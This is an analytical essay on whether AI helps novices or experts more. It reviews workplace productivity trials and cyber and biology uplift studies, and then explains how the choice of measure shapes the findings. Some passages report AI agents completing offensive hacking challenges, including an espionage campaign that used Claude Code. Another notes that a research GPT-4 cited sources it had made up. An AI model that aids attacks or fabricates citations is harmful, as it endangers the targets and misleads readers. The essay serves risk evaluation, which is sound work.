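Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and found that the benefit of AI depended on whether a task fell inside a "jagged technological frontier", their term for the limits of what AI can do well. On tasks inside the frontier, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% better, according to Cruces and colleagues. Consultants who had started in the lower half of performers improved by about 43%, and those in the upper half by about 17%. Ni and colleagues note that using AI could make performance worse on tasks outside the frontier.

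Tasks inside the frontier correspond to high accuracy in the gain model, and tasks outside it to low accuracy. The frontier is called jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on different sides of it, so a worker cannot easily tell which side a task is on. The figures for stronger and weaker consultants apply to tasks inside the frontier, and the same people may not gain most outside it.

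Iavor Bojinov and colleagues tested whether AI lets people do the job of a neighbouring profession. Their experiment, designed in 2024, involved 78 employees of IG Group, which runs a platform for trading financial derivatives. The participants were 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technologists, such as software developers and data scientists. They planned and then wrote an article about investing for the company's website, which is normally part of the web analysts' job. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes the results. The table gives each group's average grades out of 5 when they used AI.

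| | Planning | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well. The marketing specialists also wrote about as well as the analysts, but the technologists were about 13% behind. The researchers attributed this to "knowledge distance". Marketing specialists already know how to write for customers and need the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge of the subject. Technologists lack that background and struggle to tell which parts of the AI's draft need work. Seufert found a similar pattern among students, with those at the middle level able to use the help but not those at the lowest.

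These grades do not show that AI widened any gap, because they all come from work done with AI. A technologist who scored 3.42 with it might have scored 2 without it, in which case the technologists gained more than anyone. The grades do show that AI brought some people up to professional standard on one task but left them short of it on another, though there were only 12 analysts, so their averages are not precise. Worries about misuse are often about whether AI can bring an outsider up to the standard a task requires, and the answer can be no even when AI greatly improves the outsider's work.

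### Does the type of task explain the split?

Weaker performers gained the most from AI in customer support but did worse with it in Kenya, so skill alone can't explain these results.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues propose task complexity as an explanation. They call a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four criteria: how much knowledge it needs, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on each other and how much it requires knowledge of the particular context. They conclude that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks. The evidence on complex tasks is mixed and much more limited, because more than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks.

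This fits most of the trials described here. Answering the boss's email needed no specialist knowledge or outside context. Customer-support agents mostly deal with one self-contained problem at a time, and what counts as solving it is fairly clear. Running a small business probably scores high on all four. Maintaining a large software project is complex too, which may be why AI helped METR's programmers so little in early 2025. But it is easy to classify tasks in a way that fits the results once they are known. "Mixed" is also a weak prediction, since almost any result on a complex task would agree with it.

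Comparisons within a single trial are more convincing, because the people and the AI system stay the same and only the task changes. In Bojinov's experiment, the technologists kept up in planning but not in writing. AI slowed METR's programmers more on familiar tasks. In customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but were common enough for the AI to have learned from. Agents needed less help with everyday problems, and the AI presumably had too few examples of very rare ones to be much use.

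That last result also suggests why "simple" and "complex" are only rough labels. The gain was largest where the AI supplied information that the agent lacked, which depends on both the task and the person, much as it did for the students with the gas-law simulation. So the type of task explains the split better than skill does, mainly because it determines how often the AI is right and how easily a user can tell. When those two factors are held constant, skill still decides who gains. The people who know least gain most when the AI is usually right and its answers are easy to use, but knowledge becomes an advantage again when someone has to choose among plausible answers, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs did.

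A meta-analysis of programming studies gives this view limited support. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 16 estimates of how AI affects programmers' productivity and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. The study setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between results. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, where tasks tend to be short and well defined, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two gains did not differ significantly from zero.

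Maier and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between studies of students, experienced programmers and mixed groups (p = 0.138). Experience may still matter, since sixteen estimates are too few to detect anything but a large difference, as they acknowledge. They were also comparing whole studies, so if researchers test students mostly in laboratories and experienced programmers mostly on real projects, the comparison cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of the setting.

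The skill that matters might also be skill with AI. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned 179 students at Texas A&M University to study a technical subject for three days, either with the free version of ChatGPT or with any resources except language models. ChatGPT raised the average score on a test afterwards. Students' grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained, but their ability to question the AI well and to filter and check its answers did. Students who were poor at this gained little or even lost out.

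This result calls for caution because the students were studying language models. A student who is good at using ChatGPT has probably learned something about how such systems work, so skill with AI and knowledge of the subject overlap more here than they would in chemistry. Students also rated their own skill in using AI. Still, the trials at Alibaba and in Kenya did not measure this skill separately, so some of the apparent effect of expertise in those trials could be an effect of knowing how to work with a chatbot.

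### How far old models limit these results

Developers have since replaced every AI model named in these trials. The Alibaba trial used an assistant the company developed in 2023, and the Kenyan trial used GPT-4. Cruces and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model when they ran their experiment in late 2025. Most of the programming research is older still. Becker and colleagues compare their study with six earlier ones, of which five used models weaker than GPT-4 and one did not report its model.

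Better AI models should be right more often, which in the gain model moves tasks from widening towards levelling. METR's second trial suggests how fast the starting point can change for experts. Yet Maier and colleagues found that the average gain in programming stayed about the same as they added newer studies, even though AI models improved greatly from 2022 to 2025. The newer studies may have used harder and more realistic tasks, which would hide an improvement in the AI.

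Improvements in AI may also be less likely to change the Kenyan result than METR's. A programmer who rejects most of an AI's suggestions will reject fewer once the suggestions get better. A shopkeeper with ten sensible ideas from a chatbot still has to pick the two that suit her shop. A better model might give her ten better ideas, but it would make that choice easier only if it also had enough information about her business to choose for her. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which the effect of AI on inequality can change direction, perhaps more than once, as the technology improves.

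## What trials on cyber and biology tasks show

In the workplace trials, who gained most depended on how often the AI was right and how easily users could tell. Researchers have run few trials on cyber and biology tasks, and only three of the trials below gave AI to both less skilled and more skilled people.

### RAND's trial with novices and technical participants

Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 157 people in different skill tiers and gave half of them access to leading AI models of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks included three attack chains, each a series of questions that made up one complete attack on a practice system.

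On the easiest chain, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' by 5, an interaction of 13 points. Among participants who completed a challenge, AI made novices 2.2 times faster and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Both results suggest skill levelling, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. Even if the two tiers were equal in size, each tier had only about 40 people per arm, probably too few to distinguish a 13-point difference from chance.

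The speed figures cover only people who finished. If AI helped some novices finish who would otherwise have failed, they were probably among the slowest finishers. Including them would lower the measured speedup, so the real speedup for novices could be larger than 2.2 times.

Technical participants did no worse with AI, so the trial gives no sign of a reversal. Almost nobody succeeded on the two harder chains, with or without AI. This is a floor effect, in which a task is too hard to show differences between people or conditions, so these chains cannot show who would gain more from AI.

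Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every question. Onboarding uplift is expected from education research, since explanations help most when beginners have no schema to start from.

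Another explanation is that gains are easier to see on the first question, because everyone attempts it and only those who get past it can show a gain on later ones. Losing motivation may also be less of an obstacle outside a trial, because a volunteer who gets stuck loses little by giving up, while a real attacker may have a strong reason to continue.

The chatbots refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards in place. A model that never refused might have helped both groups more.

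### An earlier trial in which experts did slightly worse

The cyber result that looks most like an expertise reversal comes from *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, for which Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, which involves attacking systems, and half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge with only ordinary resources such as search engines, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with help from Meta's Llama 3 405B.

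With AI, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the challenge and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. These opposite changes in the number of phases suggest a disordinal interaction, but neither was statistically significant. The percentages are also relative to different baselines, so the difference between them is not the size of the interaction.

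A bigger problem is that the hour with AI always came second. The non-experts had more to learn from the first challenge, so practice alone could have improved their results while leaving the experts' unchanged. Wan and colleagues mention practice as a possible explanation, along with time pressure when sessions ran into people's meetings. They could have separated the effects of practice and AI by having half of each group start with the model.

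Some of the experts' comments fit the theory behind the reversal. One said the model "often decreased efficiency by trying to be more helpful than it needed to be", much as a note she doesn't need slows the electrician. Another found it good at weighing next steps but poor at identifying the specific weaknesses to try. A more accurate model would fix the second problem, but it wouldn't help the first expert if it still explained what they already knew.

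### What changed when an agent did the work

RAND researchers later gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the challenges that nearly all participants in the original trial had failed to solve (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, while the participants had been given eight hours. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck.

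When an agent does the whole task, the gain model reduces to a − s, the agent's chance of success minus the user's. On the harder chains, s was close to zero for both novices and technical participants. An agent that nearly always succeeds would raise both groups by almost 100 percentage points, so the interaction would be close to zero. On the easiest chain, technical participants who could already finish would gain less than novices. In both cases the agent would remove the gap between the groups, at least on these tasks.

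The uplift on the harder chains may therefore have gone from almost none to almost total for all users within a few months. Any period when a user's skill determined who gained could have been short, and RAND ran no trial during it.

However, the follow-up tested the agent without any new trial participants. The researchers operating it knew the challenges and that each had a solution. A novice might struggle to install the agent or fail to recognise when it had gone wrong. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installation may still put some people off, but point out that a chatbot can help with it.

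They also changed two things at once, replacing the 2025 models with newer ones and the chatbot with an agent, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed. One model started from progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money.

The practice systems also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond to it. Skill could become important again in that setting, because someone may have to choose a realistic target or decide when to stop. The follow-up is good evidence that AI assistance narrows the gap between novices and experts when the goal is clear and nobody is defending the system, but it is much less certain whether this extends to attacks on well-defended organisations.

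### Attackers banned by Anthropic

Studies of real attackers' records don't need participants to stand in for attackers, but they have no control group. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the attacker's intent and skill, the model's ability to contribute, and the actual or potential harm. Claude graded each attacker's skill from their requests and use of tools.

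Skill correlated with the rest of the score at only 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues also saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers using AI during live operations, having previously used it mainly to prepare. They conclude that technical skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift an attacker gets.

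That conclusion goes further than the data support, because the score measures what attackers did with Claude but not what they would have done without it. The records are consistent with either group gaining more. If a novice who used 16 techniques could have managed three alone, and an expert who used 20 could have managed 18, the novice gained far more. But if the novice could have copied all 16 from a website, the expert gained more.

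The sample is also limited to accounts that Anthropic caught and banned and that had enough detail for Guru and colleagues to analyse. The most capable attackers may be missing because they avoid detection or use models that no company monitors. Their absence would narrow the range of skill in the data, which tends to weaken any correlation with skill. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores. The model that grades requests could also rate an expert as a beginner if the expert hands a whole job to the agent in one short sentence.

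One case suggests that capable attackers can gain a great deal from AI. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, and describes as state-sponsored, received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Its operators had built a system in which Claude Code carried out much of the attack on its own, while people set the direction and made a few important decisions. The AI seems to have helped already skilled people get more done in the same time.

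### Competition teams that chose to use AI

Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, has published figures that appear to show both levelling and widening. They come from a three-day hacking competition in November 2025, in which 120 teams of people supervising AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. The table compares AI teams with human-only teams in the same part of the rankings, using results from Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*.

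| Teams | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed of AI teams relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

The elite teams showed the smallest advantage from AI in solve rate but the largest in speed. The company describes elite AI teams as much faster but not much more capable, and the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32.

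These comparisons are weak evidence of uplift for either group, because teams chose whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that in a later Hack The Box event, 17 of the top 25 teams had an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt AI, or AI may have made teams stronger, and a ranking cannot distinguish between these explanations.

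The tiers also depend on the results, because Hack The Box sorted teams by their final ranking, which AI had already affected. A middling team that AI lifted into the top 5% would count as elite. If teams with and without AI shared one ranking, those near the top must have solved fairly similar numbers of challenges, so the gap in solve rates would shrink there regardless of who gained most from AI. If the company ranked them separately, the top 5% of AI teams contained only six teams.

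Accounts of the weaker teams' speed also conflict. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% ahead on median time across all teams that solved a challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes AI teams as marginally slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got caught in unproductive loops. All three could be true if most AI teams were quick and a few were very slow, since slow teams raise an average much more than a median. That would fit the idea that beginners struggle to notice when an agent has gone wrong, but showing this would take a trial with random assignment.

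### Biology trials with AI for novices only

In biology, the two largest recent trials gave AI only to novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. None had more than two weeks' experience in the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus.

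The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. Participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

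AI may still have helped people get further before they failed. The AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This resembles the onboarding in RAND's trial. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not originally planned this analysis, and the interval includes a reduction in the success rate.

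The researchers looked for interactions only on the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at most of the others. Prior experience of biology did not significantly change the effect of AI (P = 0.27). We can learn almost nothing about experts from this result, because 84% of the participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience.

In these tests, reasoning scores predicted success about equally well in both arms, with an odds ratio of 1.95 without AI and 1.84 with it. In Merrill's experiment, giving students rules reduced their need for reasoning ability. The language models do not seem to have had that effect here, though the estimates are imprecise.

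Hong and colleagues think expertise could help people use AI in a laboratory. On a task that needed careful planning, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate. An expert might have caught the errors and asked better follow-up questions. Participants in both arms also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. An expert already has those skills, so might need only better planning to finish.

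This is the widening prediction, and the researchers suggest it could explain why trained scientists in other studies have worked successfully with AI. It remains a hypothesis because their trial included no experts.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology problems. The novices could use either several language models or the internet alone. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with the models, or roughly three and a half times as high. They describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

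Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the eight sets, and novices with AI beat these experts on three of them. The table shows the results for one set, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology.

| | Internet only | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points |
| Experts | 22.2% | Not tested | Unknown |

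Every pattern remains possible. If experts with AI scored 27.7%, they would gain 5.5 points and AI would have levelled the two groups. They would need to score 44.8% to gain as much as the novices, and a higher score would mean that AI widened the gap. A score below 22.2% would be a reversal, with AI helping novices but hurting experts. Hong's trial has no results for experts with or without AI, so it provides even less evidence about an interaction.

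The comparison between assisted novices and unassisted experts is still useful for judging whether AI can substitute for training, but the novices had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novices' scores on the written questions also come from only ten people, who each answered many questions and alternated between working with and without AI.

On most of the problem sets, the best language model alone did better than novices who used language models. On LAB-Bench, for example, the best model scored 60.5% and the assisted novices scored 42.2%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Research on radiologists suggests that experts might defer less, in which case they would gain less than their knowledge would allow.

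Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the most important scientific paper for one long task, and AI did not improve scores. The group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with it 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models may have had little to add once people had the key information. Experts often know such information already, so the result slightly supports the idea that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. The evidence is weak because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

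Researchers cannot fill the gap by using experts' results from another trial. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, which found no significant uplift from Claude 3. Subtracting that result from the novices' gain in Zhang's study would mix the effect of expertise with differences in the tasks, the scoring and above all the models.

### OpenAI's trial with students and experts

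One early biology trial did include both experts and novices, with and without AI. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students with at least one university biology course on written questions about biological threats. The researchers randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

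| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.25 | +0.88 |
| Completeness | +0.41 | +0.82 |

The experts gained more than the novices on both measures, and their gain in accuracy was 0.63 points larger. The gain model predicts that the gap will widen in this way when answers are often wrong and hard to check. But each group had only about 25 people, and none of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

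The main problem is that students and experts used different models, which a larger sample would not have solved. For security reasons, OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly. The students had the standard version, and some spent a lot of time dealing with its refusals. So the 0.63 points could come from the experts' knowledge or from their more helpful model.

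Refusals alone may be too rare to explain the difference, since by one count they appeared in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. But the research version also behaved differently when neither model refused, so counting refusals understates how much the two treatments differed. For example, the research version gave longer lists and more readily cited sources, some of which it had made up.

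About half of the students also used language models every day, compared with very few of the experts, which should have favoured the students. The experts asked more detailed questions in a small sample of conversations that OpenAI examined. The students were more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. OpenAI rightly declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups, so the only biology trial here with all four groups does not show whether students or experts gain more.

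In these three trials, the less skilled group appeared to gain more on cyber tasks and the more skilled group on biology questions. This gives some support to the earlier prediction that expertise would matter more in biology, because errors there take longer to show. But each of the three differences between groups could be due to chance. One is also confounded by practice, and another by the choice of model. In addition, OpenAI's participants only wrote answers and did not have to find out whether they worked.

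### Whose uplift matters more?

A report by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, distinguishes AI that helps less sophisticated attackers get started from AI that strengthens capable groups such as those working for governments. Even perfect trials would not establish which is more dangerous, because a larger gain in a trial does not necessarily mean a larger increase in harm.

The argument for worrying more about experts is that a serious attack has many steps, so AI can help a novice with each one and still leave the whole attack very unlikely to succeed, as nearly all of Hong's participants found. An expert may need help with only one step. OpenAI found that dangerous biological information is already easy to find online, yet bioterrorism is rare, and inferred that the main obstacles are more likely to be getting access to laboratories and practical expertise. If so, better chatbot answers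 help people most if they already have both. Capable attackers may also choose more damaging targets, and AI can let them attack more often, as the espionage campaign suggests.

Those who focus on novices can reply that very few experts try to do harm, though they already have the ability. Lack of ability is therefore probably not the main obstacle for experts, but it may be for some novices, who are far more numerous. Zhang and colleagues make this argument when they warn that AI is widening the pool of people with access to rare knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* goes further and defines "real uplift" as raising a naïve person's practical skills to the point of competence. By that definition, AI cannot give an expert real uplift, however much faster it makes them.

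Some simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. The extra harm from AI in each group is

number of attackers × rise in the chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4% for 10,000 novice attackers and from 20% to 30% for 100 expert attackers. Novices then carry out 30 more successful attacks and experts 10 more. If each successful novice attack does one unit of harm and each expert attack does five, novices add 30 units and experts add 50. With 20,000 novices, novices would add 60 units, more than the experts. Trials can estimate only the change in the chance of success, not the number of attackers or the harm per attack. Even that change is difficult to estimate for novices, because no trial of ordinary size could detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.4%.

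There are still practical reasons to study novices. They are easier to recruit, and Gupta and colleagues found that many developers' safety rules concern people without expertise. But a biology trial teaches its participants something about dangerous subjects, which is partly why OpenAI kept its sample small. This concern is greater for students than for experts, who already know much of the material.

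For cyberattacks, the argument that having many steps holds novices back has weakened since RAND's follow-up, because an agent that completes the whole chain does not leave a novice stuck at the fourth question. The argument remains stronger in biology, where someone still has to do the physical work, although Hong's trial tested only models from mid-2025.

The dispute also tends to overlook people between the two extremes. A programmer who has never attacked a system may know enough to use an AI's answers while still lacking much of the knowledge in them, like the middle-level students in Seufert's experiment. Hack The Box claims that mid-career staff have the most to gain, but its evidence is that AI's advantage peaked on challenges of medium difficulty, at 3.89 times the human solve rate. This result describes the challenges, not the people attempting them. The technical participants in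 RAND's trial provide a better test. They gained less than the novices on the easiest chain, where they presumably needed less help. The harder chains should have suited them better, but almost nobody finished those.

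## How the choice of measure can change who appears to gain more

Most of the trials above report gains in percentage points, but some report ratios or speeds. The same results can show novices gaining more on one measure and experts gaining more on another. This can happen even in a perfect trial with thousands of participants, because the disagreement comes from how each measure calculates gains.

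### A five-step task

Suppose a task has five steps that succeed or fail independently, and all five must succeed. AI raises a novice's chance on each step from 0.3 to 0.6 and an expert's from 0.8 to 0.9. The novice's chance of completing the task then rises from 0.24% (0.3⁵) to 7.8% (0.6⁵), and the expert's rises from 33% (0.8⁵) to 59% (0.9⁵).

| Measure | Novice | Expert | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
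| Chance of success on each step | 30% → 60% (+30 points) | 80% → 90% (+10 points) | Novice |
| Chance of completing the task | 0.24% → 7.8% (+7.5 points) | 33% → 59% (+26 points) | Expert |
| The same, as a ratio | 32 times | 1.8 times | Novice |
| Relative fall in the chance of failing | 8% | 39% | Expert |
| Average steps completed before the first failure | 0.4 → 1.4 (+1.0) | 2.7 → 3.7 (+1.0) | About equal |
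| Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | 5% → 80% (+75 points) | Almost 100% either way | Novice |
| Average attempts needed for one success | About 410 → 13 | 3.1 → 1.7 | Novice |

The ratio is so large for the novice because AI doubles the chance of success on each of five steps, which multiplies the chance of finishing by 32. But the novice started from almost nothing, so more than nine attempts in ten still fail. The expert's chance on each step rises by only an eighth, but the expert was already getting through most steps, so the improvement often determines whether the expert finishes. Ratios can also favor the expert if we compare failures instead of successes.

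### Which measure answers which question

To count new capable attackers, researchers must first decide what success rate makes someone capable. If the standard is a 5% chance of success per attempt, AI makes the novice capable, and the expert already was. If it is 10%, AI creates no new capable attackers. If it is 50%, AI makes the expert capable but leaves the novice far short. The count can't be worked out from a gain of "32 times" or "26 points" alone, because it depends on each person's success rate with and without AI.

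The gain in percentage points is the right measure for the expected number of successful attacks. The expert's gain here is about 3.5 times the novice's (26 ÷ 7.5), so novices add more successes only if they make more than about 3.5 times as many attempts.

When a single success would be a disaster, it matters more whether a persistent attacker ever succeeds. With 20 attempts, the novice gains 75 points and the expert gains almost nothing, the reverse of the result for one attempt. The 80% figure is probably too high because it is calculated as if attempts were independent, and a novice who fails because they misunderstand a step will probably fail there again.

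Measured by time saved, the novice appears to gain far more. If each attempt takes a day, AI cuts the novice's average wait for a success from over a year to about 13 days, and the expert's from three days to less than two. However, few novices would have kept trying for a year without AI. The expert's saving is small but recurs with every attack, so it is a better guide to throughput uplift.

Writers can easily confuse one measure with another when reporting results. MSP Channel's *AI vs. human* describes the elite AI teams' speed advantage in the Hack The Box competition as up to 4.1 times more "output" within a set timeframe. If output meant challenges solved over the whole competition, this would contradict their solve rate, which was only 1.7 times as high.

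### Differences that disappear on another scale

Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10% and experts' from 30% to 60%. Experts gain 30 percentage points and novices gain 5, which looks like a clear interaction between expertise and AI assistance. But both rates doubled, and equal ratios become equal differences on a logarithmic scale, so a researcher who analysed the logarithm of the success rate would find no interaction.

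Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why this is a problem for psychology. He imagined an experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, and recall falls further under one condition than under another. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster under that condition, because the recall rate is only an indirect measure of how much information remains in memory, and nobody knows the exact relationship between the two. Loftus drew four possible curves for that relationship. With two of them, information also faded faster under that condition. With the third it faded equally fast under both, and with the fourth it faded more slowly under that condition.

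Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example they credit to Loftus. On a 100-kilometre drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The gains are equal when measured in speed but not in time, so a finding of no interaction depends on the scale as much as a finding of one does.

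Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if some order-preserving rescaling would eliminate it. Such a rescaling can stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, but a higher result stays higher. So if AI helps novices and harms experts on one scale, it does so on every such rescaling. A disordinal interaction like this one therefore supports a more general conclusion than an ordinal one, even when both are equally significant.

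The lines can also cross if AI helps both groups but novices overtake experts. Suppose novices rise from 10% to 60% and experts from 50% to 55%. The novices' rise includes the whole of the experts' rise, so stretching parts of the scale can't make the experts' gain larger. In the five-step task, the novice's rise (0.24% to 7.8%) and the expert's (33% to 59%) don't overlap, so stretching parts of the scale can make either gain the larger one.

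At Alibaba, customer ratings rose for the lowest-rated agents and fell for the highest-rated. No rescaling of the ratings could remove this pattern, although that doesn't rule out regression to the mean. Few published interactions are this robust to rescaling. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions from the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, and only four clearly crossed. They also asked 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, to interpret an interaction that rescaling could remove, and only four recognised that it could.

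Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend Loftus's point into a rule that the smallest of the three effects in a table of four results is always uninterpretable. Here the three effects are the average effect of AI, the average lead of experts over novices, and the interaction. In the hypothetical trial, AI raised novices from 10% to 30% and experts from 60% to 65%, so the average effect of AI is 12.5 points and the experts' average lead is 42.5. The interaction is 7.5, because statisticians halve the 15-point difference between the two gains to make it comparable with the other effects. The interaction is the smallest of the three, so some rescaling would remove it.

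But that rescaling would have to be unusual. In that trial, novices gain more both in points and as a ratio, and their failures also fall by a larger percentage (22% against 12.5%). Although rescaling could in principle remove both interactions, a result that holds on every common measure deserves more trust than the five-step result, where the common measures disagree.

Loftus's warning also applies to inferring a hidden quantity from a measured one. Someone counting successful attacks cares about the completion rate itself, so the expert's extra 26 points are real regardless of the result on another scale. But they don't show that AI added more to the expert's underlying ability than to the novice's. For the same reason, a larger gain for novices on an ordinary test score is weak evidence about a mechanism such as working-memory load.

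### Tests that are too hard or too easy

Loftus assumed that no success rate was exactly 0% or 100%. At those limits a test gives the same score to people of different ability, and no rescaling can recover the difference.

A ceiling can create a false interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues use a hypothetical curve in which the chance of recalling a word is

1 − exp(−(information ÷ 50)⁶).

Two people can lose the same amount of information about a word, but only one of them may seem to have forgotten anything when tested. If both lose 30 units, the one who started with 65 goes from a 99% chance of recalling the word to 11%, while the one who started with 100 still has a chance above 99.9%.

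The same thing happens in an AI trial if the test is too easy for experts. Suppose AI improves everyone's work by 20 marks' worth, but the test stops at 100. Novices rise from 40 to 60, while experts rise only from 90 to 100. The trial shows novices gaining twice as much, and researchers might report skill levelling that is entirely due to the test's upper limit. Hack The Box's figures may have a milder version of this problem. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, which limits how much AI could raise the top teams' solve rate, but not their speed.

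A measure can hide a real interaction when many people get the lowest possible score. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* found that people who had repeated the material more often mostly did not forget it more slowly. But after a week, 9 of the 20 people who had repeated it only twice scored zero. Their scores could not fall any lower, and the researchers acknowledge that this floor effect may have concealed faster forgetting.

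In the five-step task, a floor effect can hide the novices' gain. In a trial with 40 people in each arm, we would expect no novices to finish without AI and about three to finish with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among experts, about 13 would finish without AI and 24 with it, which is much harder to attribute to chance. AI multiplied the novices' success rate by 32, but a careless reader would conclude from these results that it helps only experts. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against this inference. Very high or very low performance makes small differences hard to detect, so the lack of a significant effect there is not evidence that there was none.

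*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends checking for floor and ceiling effects in a pilot. That won't always be enough with AI, because the same test can go from too hard to too easy. RAND's participants scored at the floor on the harder hacking challenges, and within months an agent solved them all.

Researchers who discover a floor effect after a study can repeat the analysis using only the data where people scored reasonably well. *The fate of visual long term memories for images across weeks* compared how well adults and children remembered meaningful and meaningless images. Memory for images seen only once or very briefly might have reached the floor, so the researchers reanalysed only those shown twice for about two seconds each time. The difference between the two kinds of image still changed over the weeks. Researchers running an AI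 trial could do the same with its easier tasks, as long as they don't choose those tasks to get the result they want.

### Why speed among finishers is misleading

Many trials report how long the task took among people who completed it, since nobody else has a finishing time. AI changes who finishes, so the finishers in the two arms are no longer comparable.

Suppose ten novices have eight hours for a task, and we could somehow watch the same ten people with and without AI.

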